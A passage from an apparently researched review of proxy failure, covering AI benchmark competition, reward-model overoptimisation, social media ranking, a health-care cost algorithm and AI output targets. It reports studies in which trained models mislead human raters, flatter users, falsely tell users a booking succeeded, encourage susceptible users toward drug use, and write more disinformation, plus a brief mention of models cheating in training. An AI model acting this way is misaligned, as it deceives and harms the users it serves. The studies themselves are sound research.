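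Turnover may have the same effect on an organisation without changing anyone's mind. As the people who chose a metric leave, they are replaced by others who may never have learned what it was for.

### Proxy failure without people

A similar pattern appears where nobody has values to lose. Neth takes the term "proxy failure" from John and colleagues, whose theory covers brains, animals and institutions. They argue that whenever a system rewards or selects by an imperfect proxy, it creates pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse measure of the goal. In such a system, one part selects or rewards (a government, a peahen, a brain), and the success of other parts depends on the proxy.

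In colonial Hanoi, the French authorities paid a bounty for each rat's tail. People cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed, and some raised rats for their tails. A peahen can learn something about a peacock's health from his tail, but once peahens choose mates by their tails, evolution favours males that put more into the tail than health alone would justify. Dopamine helps the brain learn which actions are worth repeating, and addictive drugs raise it directly, without the benefits that normally go with it.

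Proxy failure requires only variation and a reward. As the peacock's tail shows, it can happen without anyone being dishonest or forgetting the goal. The biological cases also suggest that competition corrects a proxy when the success of those who choose depends on the real goal. A peahen that chooses badly has fewer surviving chicks, so evolution acts on her preference as well as on the peacock's tail. Similarly, a firm that promotes the wrong people may lose customers to one that promotes the right ones. But if those who choose are also judged by the proxy, competition makes the problem worse.

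### Competition for money

AI laboratories compete for investors and customers, many of whom cannot easily judge a model themselves. A laboratory may therefore have to pursue high scores on a benchmark even when its managers understand the benchmark's limits.

Suppose the earlier example has two laboratories with ten units of effort each. The balanced laboratory splits its effort evenly, and the score-chaser splits it nine to one. In the first year the balanced laboratory produces a value of 5 and the score-chaser 3. Investors see only the scores, 5 and 9, and divide the next year's 20 units in that proportion. The balanced laboratory gets 7.1 units and produces a value of 3.6, while the score-chaser gets 12.9 and produces 3.9. By the third year the values are 2.4 and 4.6. The balanced laboratory still produces more value per unit, but it now produces less in total because it receives far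 fewer units.

The balanced laboratory's managers could reasonably conclude that they should chase the score too. Both laboratories would then keep ten units and produce a value of 3 each. From the third year on, that is more than the balanced laboratory could produce by holding out. But their combined value would be 6 every year, compared with 8, then 7.4, then 6.9 if it held out. Chasing the score therefore helps a laboratory survive competition and keep contributing something, but it doesn't follow that the public gains. If both laboratories agreed to keep an even split, they would produce 10 a year between them, but each would be tempted to break the agreement.

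All this depends on investors looking only at scores. If they could see value, the balanced laboratory would get 12.5 of the 20 units in the second year. It therefore matters how quickly investors learn about customers' experience.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built a much more detailed simulation, with six laboratories, four kinds of funder, a regulator, the media and 51 customer groups. Funders consider scores, market share, press coverage and safety incidents. Customers choose models partly by published scores, but their satisfaction depends on what the models can do. The laboratories do not know exactly which abilities each benchmark rewards, and they learn by comparing expected and actual scores. Scores and satisfaction diverge when benchmarks reward a different mix of abilities from the one customers need, and laboratories discover that investing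 for the benchmark raises scores faster.

Dave and colleagues then tested a popular remedy, keeping the benchmark's questions and weights secret. This narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden weights favoured. Secrecy stops a laboratory from preparing for particular questions, but it cannot help if the benchmark as a whole rewards the wrong things. Dave and colleagues assume that money flows towards high scorers, so their simulation cannot be evidence that investors behave this way. They present it as a source of hypotheses. Chan (2026) also discusses the link between benchmarks and funding in *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation*.

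### The case for metrics

A fixed wage solves the builder's problem, but investors cannot fund every laboratory equally. Without a shared test, they would probably choose by reputation and personal connections. A small laboratory with no famous founders can use a benchmark score to show that its model matches a large company's. Many institutions adopted metrics because personal judgement had been unfair. Abandoning a metric may bring back the favouritism it replaced, which might waste even more money than the score-chasing laboratory in the example does.

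This defence works only if everyone takes the same test and reports the result. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), developers now establish how their models compare mainly in press releases and company blog posts, where they highlight selected benchmarks. When each company chooses its own tests, readers can't use the published results to compare the models.

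Better reporting could keep much of the benefit of measurement. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, recommends that providers publish performance by type of task, so that each organisation can weight the results for its own work. A hospital that needs summaries of patients' notes could then ignore the results for programming. If many customers weighted the results differently, a laboratory would also have no single total to maximise, though this would not help with qualities that no test covers.

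A company that pays for better tests helps its rivals as much as itself. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that governments fund the testing of advanced AI as a public good, as they fund standards laboratories, and keep it independent of the companies being tested. Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach full marks, but this is manageable if developers keep producing new ones. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with two of the research group's benchmark developers, discusses why the problem is less alarming than it seems and how AI can speed up the development of new benchmarks.

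### Telling the explanations apart

The theories can all be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about what happens when circumstances change.

| Explanation | If the reward for the score ends | If a better measure becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask incentives | Effort returns to the neglected work | The employer switches to it |
| Value capture | People go on chasing the score | People see little need for it |
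| Competition | Laboratories rebalance once their rivals' scores stop attracting money too | A laboratory switches once investors and customers do |

The multitask model also predicts that when a score carries a stronger reward, people will do less of the unmeasured work that competes with the scored work for their effort. To test this, someone has to assess the unmeasured work by other means before and after the change. If it holds steady or improves, the two kinds of work were probably complementary, and the stronger reward was justified.

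If competition for money is the main cause, laboratories with secure funding should chase scores less than those that must soon raise more money. A rich parent company would then give some protection against goal displacement. If secure laboratories chase scores just as hard, value capture or internal bonuses become more likely explanations.

Ending a bonus is the most informative test of whether people pursue a measure only for the bonus, because those who do should then stop pursuing it. Organisations seldom end a bonus for some staff and not others, so the clearest evidence is likely to come from experiments on surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the goal.

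## Experiments that train models and people on a proxy

Unlike most organisations, experimenters can compare a proxy with the goal. They choose a goal they can measure, train a model or a person on an imperfect proxy instead, and then measure how well the goal was met.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on, using OpenAI's now outdated GPT-3 models. They needed to measure the goal many thousands of times, and human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced human judgement with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They called this the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of its choices to train smaller proxy reward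 models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n selection, the gain in gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from where they started. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and the best of 60,000 gives about 3.2. The constant α is the initial rate at which the gold score rises, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain.

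The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero. The gain at that point is α²/(4β), and the score falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Ten answers already give a gain of 0.90, and 60,000 still give 1.16, so most of the benefit comes early and a developer who overshoots with best-of-n loses little. The gain would fall to zero at about 200 billion answers.

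Gao and colleagues settled on this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it held. That makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact. For reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, they found a different curve:

R = d(α − β ln d)

This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning moved the model much further for the same improvement, so the same value of d represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

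Larger proxy models had a smaller β and could withstand more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. The usual penalty for changing the language model too much worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. They also compared two sizes of language model and found that the larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

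Developers can also collect fresh ratings and retrain the reward model during training. On the reinforcement-learning curve, splitting the training into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final score, if α and β stay the same from round to round. Doubling the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount whether it goes from one to two or from eight to sixteen. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a similar pattern in practice, in which retraining slows the decline but each repetition gains less.

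Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but too much optimisation can still make its answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports this decline, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The curve previously used for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for the models' habit of writing longer answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

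Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much more data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they looked for the number of answers, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts. The peak gain grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only about 40%.

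Their theory also implies that the KL divergence at which developers stop optimising should grow in line with ln M. For best-of-n, the divergence is close to ln n − 1, so a developer who doubles M, the number of comparisons, can choose among roughly twice as many answers. The trend persisted when the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the labels. But for the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as its square root. Aouad and colleagues also did not test human preferences or train a language model against their proxies.

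A gold model is itself a proxy, trained on human ratings. If raters favour a confident tone, the gold model and the proxies trained on its choices may all score confident answers higher. The answers' usefulness to users could then peak before the gold score does, and the experiment would not detect the decline. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second gap, between what raters choose and what people want.

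### Raters who cannot check the answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied that gap with human judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's ratings. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the passage, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students with experience of the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions in each task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgements.

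| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

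After training, the model's answers were hardly more correct, but its invented evidence looked more authoritative and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness does not explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

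Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the code for the reading task and found serious problems (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). During training, the code cut each passage to a small fraction of its length. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. So the language model usually had to guess, and the reward model could only score how good the argument for the guess sounded.

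Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they truncated the passages again, accuracy fell back to about chance, but they still did not see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell. The missing text explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but the cause of the original pattern remains unclear. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

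In the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original researchers reply that popular training software commonly shortens texts in this way, and that they withheld the passage because real raters have no time to check long documents either. That is true of some rating work, but the original paper presented its set-up as ordinary practice and did not mention the cuts.

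The evaluators did approve more wrong answers after training, but the critique undermines the claim that ordinary training on ratings has this effect. The reading task shows what can happen when neither the model in training nor the judge can check the facts, which may well be the case when people ask AI systems about things that nobody in the training process understands. The programming result holds up better because most of the problems were complete and the evaluators could run the code.

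### Raters who like to be agreed with

Even people who are well placed to judge an answer may prefer a flattering one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the advice more highly, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

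This is unusually direct evidence of a gap between a proxy and a goal, because the people who gave the good ratings were also the ones harmed. But the harm is harder to measure than the ratings. Shortly after the conversation, participants reported what they intended to do, and some of them may have been in the right. The fall in average willingness to make amends is worrying mainly because the sycophantic model encouraged everyone equally, whatever they had done.

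A slight preference of this kind among raters can have a large effect on a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training increases agreement with false beliefs whenever agreeing answers are overrepresented among those the reward model scores highly. In the idealised form of training they analyse, if the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correction, each unit of optimisation pressure multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7. A model that initially agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers would then agree in 40% after one unit and 65% after two.

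The size of the effect also depends on the model's starting point. If the model never agreed with the false belief initially, there would be nothing to amplify, so the risk is greatest on questions where its answers vary. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such differences in reward were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. Their remedy reduces the reward for agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. This requires developers to recognise when a user's belief is false, which is easier in arithmetic than in a disagreement between friends.

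### Training on users' reactions

Paid raters usually judge answers to questions that somebody else asked, and the model has no information about the raters. If developers train on users' reactions instead, the model can adapt its behaviour to the person giving the feedback. To study the effects of this, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small open model that had already been through safety training and trained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Other language models played the users.

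In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Simulated users gave poor feedback when told about the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot began to encourage them.

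In one version of this second setting, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would have received bad feedback from the other 98%, so the highest reward went to one that encouraged only the susceptible 2%. The chatbot learned to do this, identifying those users from descriptions of their character. The effect persisted in a variant that did not describe them as gullible. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from this kind of feedback.

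Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change, presumably because their questions lacked the cues that triggered it. Adding ordinary safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the model was getting safer. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model tried to discourage users in subtler ways instead of lying outright.

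The researchers instructed some simulated users to reward harmful replies, so training on those users unsurprisingly produced harmful replies. The experiment cannot show how many real users behave this way. Its more valuable findings are that a tiny minority of such users can be enough to produce harmful replies and that averages over all users can hide the harm. Neither finding depends much on how realistic the other simulated users were.

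Meta has run a milder version with real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of its chatbot's messages would receive a heart. They then trained three language models that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each model answered at least a million prompts from users assigned to it at random. A weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%.

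Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand, so a 28% increase is roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in the researchers' own tests, and helpfulness fell more at the highest weight. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. When the researchers pushed the heart score too far, the model began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

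Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. But this correlation may arise because people who already like a chatbot give more hearts. The live test shows that training on a reaction produces more of that reaction, but it did not measure whether users got better help. The falling helpfulness score is only a warning sign, since it also came from a reward model. OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT in 2025, when an update made it noticeably more flattering.

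Behaviour learned from a flawed reward may also spread beyond the training task. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that had learned to cheat in training also behaved worse in unrelated situations.

### Sales, votes and engagement

Hearts and ratings are at least supposed to measure what users think of an answer. A company that uses a language model to write advertisements wants sales, which don't measure whether customers are well informed. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience with sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The audience was twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, who each read two competing messages and chose one. The researchers then trained the models on the winning messages and, in a version they call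 text feedback, also trained them to predict the audience's comments.

The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of its contests against the original. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content.

| Setting and model | Gain in win rate | Share of messages with harmful content, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
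| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouragement of unsafe behaviour: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; encouragement of unsafe behaviour: 1.0% to 1.4% |

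Harmful content increased in nearly every case, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some of the falsehoods were small. One pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention, and one post changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80.

El and Zou call this a bargain, in which models gain competitive success but behave more harmfully. Their results only partly fit that description. Their best-known numbers, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, come from two different training runs. The run with the 6.3-point gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation. When the researchers trained Qwen on winning sales pitches alone, misrepresentation rose by 57% with almost no gain in sales.

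That last case suggests that further training may itself have made the models less careful, regardless of what the audience preferred. The main comparison is between trained models and the untrained originals. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would have helped to separate the effect of further training from the effect of the audience's preferences. The 57% rise also rests on small numbers. The test covered 1,024 products, and if the model wrote one pitch for each, misleading pitches rose from about nine to about fifteen. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which nearly tripled.

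A simulated audience is a proxy for customers and voters, and a model trained on it may learn to exploit its peculiarities, as with any other proxy. El and Zou partly addressed this by showing pairs of sales pitches to real people. They preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, so the gain carried over to human readers in that setting. But these people only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and spent no money. Real customers can also return a disappointing product or leave a bad review, so the most misleading pitches might do worse in a real market than in a single simulated choice.

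### Managers who are paid by a measure

Managers, unlike a language model in training, normally know what the goal is. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler tested whether pay can lead people to confuse a goal with its measure, an error called surrogation, in experiments where participants played managers. For example, a manager whose company wants loyal customers may come to think of a survey score as customer loyalty, and reject a project that would please customers but leave the score unchanged.

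*Lost in Translation* (2012) compared participants paid on a single measure of a strategy with participants paid on several. Those paid on a single measure were more prone to surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the strategy itself. The finding complicates the contrast between multitask incentives and value capture. If pay changes how managers see the strategy as well as what they do, ending the bonus may not be enough to return their attention to the neglected work.

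Using several measures probably helps because they sometimes conflict, which forces a manager to think about what they are all meant to capture. An AI laboratory that judges its models on ten benchmarks might get some of this protection, but it would lose much of it by averaging the scores into one index, because people could then mistake a higher index for progress.

Choi and colleagues found another remedy in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013). Participants who had helped choose the strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures. This fits the idea that turnover contributes to goal displacement, since newcomers had no part in the choice. A laboratory could involve its engineers in deciding what a new model is for before giving them a score to raise.

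The participants briefly played a role in an invented company. The experiments therefore show that pay can produce this confusion quickly, but they don't show how strong it can become. Years of bonuses and promotions might entrench it, but a manager who has worked with a measure for years has also had more chances to see it fail.

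## Measurements of deployed systems: feeds, health care and software work

Social media companies, hospitals and software firms rely on proxy measures for years, and the results affect users, patients and products. Studies of these systems can therefore show how far a target diverges from its purpose in practice. However, researchers have to find their own measure of the purpose and can seldom change the target themselves.

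### How a feed ranks posts

A social media feed has far more posts than anyone will read, so software ranks them. For each post, it predicts how likely the user is to respond in various ways. It typically assigns points to each kind of response, combines the predictions into one score and puts the highest-scoring posts first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

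The points assigned to each reaction can change which post ranks first. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a cousin's wedding photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. A provocative article has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment. If likes and comments both earn one point, the photo scores 0.21 and the article 0.09. If every comment, angry or friendly, earns ten points, the photo scores 0.30 and the article 0.45, so the article ranks first.

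### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made a change of this kind in early 2018. Its users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, according to internal documents that Metz described for CNN Business. The company's new score, "meaningful social interactions", gave different points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and accounted for the relationship between the people involved. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* adds that comments and emotional emojis earned more points than likes because the company considered them more meaningful. Facebook also wanted people to spend less time passively watching video.

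The new score was therefore partly an attempt to replace a crude proxy with a better one. But Facebook also needed to reverse the fall in engagement, and comments could do that whether or not they were friendly.

Interactions did start to pick up, but the change also rewarded outrage, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal report on internal memos. Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021) quotes company researchers, who found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism. The head of BuzzFeed, a publisher that relied on Facebook for readers, complained about the change in an email quoted by The Wall Street Journal (2021). One BuzzFeed post about things white people say had received 16,000 comments, many criticising the publisher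 or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals had trouble reaching people.

These documents are good evidence of what Facebook's staff believed, since staff wrote them for colleagues rather than critics. They are weaker evidence of how much anger the new score caused, because American politics was growing more hostile anyway. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports the company's version of this argument.

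The documents give better evidence of what governed the company's decisions. Hagey and Horwitz report that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, resisted proposed fixes. Common Dreams (2020) quotes a 2018 presentation warning the company's leaders that its algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". The leaders kept the score despite this warning, so they probably had not confused the score with its purpose, and value capture is an unlikely explanation.

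Money is a more likely explanation. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes a field experiment in which researchers hid toxic posts from users' feeds. Those users spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook, and saw and clicked on fewer advertisements.

### What users say they want

Milli and colleagues surveyed Twitter users to test whether the platform's ranking served them. In February 2023, 806 people let a browser extension record the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, shuffled the two sets together and asked the person about every tweet. They needed the recent tweets for comparison because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

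The tweets that Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger than recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about that side. Readers still wanted to see the selected tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. The preference reversed only for political tweets, where readers rated the ranking's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Engagement was therefore a weak but usable proxy for what readers wanted overall, but it was misleading for political tweets.

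The researchers then simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's feed, but mostly because it showed fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Stated preferences are also a proxy, and a feed built on them might please its users while showing them little of what their opponents think. The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter's ranking had picked, so a feed with more civil tweets to choose from might do better.

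Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, surveyed 715 users of X, formerly Twitter, about 19 values ranging from humility to hedonism. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely than compatible ones to appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed. The researchers' explanation, reported in Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), is that people engage more with posts they disagree with and the platform treats that engagement as a desire for more such posts. The study did not change anyone's feed.

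### Experiments that change the feed

Researchers have to assign a feed ranking at random to find out how it affects people. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta during the 2020 US election. Their paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, covers about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Some of them received a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithmic feed.

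Users whose feeds were changed spent much less time on the platforms and, on Facebook, saw less uncivil content. But they saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, so the usual algorithm had been limiting some untrustworthy content. After three months, the change had no measurable effect on polarisation or political knowledge.

This result is strong evidence that a few months of engagement ranking does not noticeably polarise individual users. It is less informative about goal displacement, because Facebook never adopted engagement as a measure of political harmony. A feed could waste people's time or show them posts they dislike without changing how they feel about the other party. Milli and colleagues also point out that such an experiment cannot detect how ranking affects what everyone writes. If publishers had already turned to outrage, their posts would have appeared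 in the chronological feed too.

A further limitation is that most participants had used the algorithm for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and made opinions on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those accounts after it was switched off.

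An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had. But Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on or off had no effect on hostility between the parties, so such lasting effects do not explain why Guess and colleagues found none.

Other researchers have built their own rankings, which lets them identify what caused a difference. Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues, who randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. A feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. The third feed reduced the influence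 of extreme users and very frequent posters. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

Ranking by engagement did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. The researchers' ranking system may have been less effective than those of large companies, which have much more data and have had years to refine theirs.

The largest test of alternatives suggests that no single replacement satisfies everyone. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. Its five rankings favoured, for example, news from credible sources or posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value. On average, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.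 This effect is small, but it equals about two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States.

People shown the new rankings spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly fewer positive experiences. A company that adopted such a ranking might lose very little engagement, but it could not assume its users would be happier.

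### Predicted cost as a stand-in for illness

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give very ill patients extra appointments and access to specially trained nurses. They use software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such product, which affected millions of people. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and hospitals treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need.

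Two patients might have equally serious diabetes and heart disease. One sees doctors regularly, at a cost of $10,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic, misses appointments and costs $6,000. A programme that accepts patients with a predicted cost above $8,000 would take only the first, even if its software predicted both costs perfectly. More data or a better model would not help, because the software predicts cost and the programme needs a measure of illness.

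In the United States, Black patients have poorer access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the product's maker on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score fell by 84%.

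This is some of the clearest evidence of a harmful proxy in any deployed system. The researchers could measure illness from medical records, independently of the score, and work out who would qualify under a different target. They did not show how much healthier the additional patients would become, which depends on how well the programmes work.

The score that hospitals used to make decisions differed from medical need from the first day, so this case involves no drift. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* calls past spending a common benchmark for medical need, and the designers had reason to choose it. Bills exist for every insured patient, whereas illness is harder to summarise in a single number. The programmes were also supposed to save money, so cost was partly relevant to their purpose. But the possible savings would come from preventing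 complications through better care, and total spending is a poor guide to those complications too.

### Doubling output with AI

Software firms have recently set explicit targets for what their staff should produce with AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced such a target in June 2025. The stated goal was to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product.

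Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, with developers whose AI use did not change over the same months as a control. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to grow with use, reaching roughly one and a half times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and the researchers could not determine how much of it AI caused. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

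A developer could meet such a target by splitting one change into several. The researchers checked for this and found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 lines to 61. Routine maintenance did not take a growing share of the work, and extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. Only a small part of the increase coincided with the announcement of the target. There is little sign that people manipulated the count.

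Human review, which the target left out, declined. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. If these percentages apply to the same months as the growth in volume, about nine times as many pull requests went through without human review. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, covering 84% of pull requests by the end.

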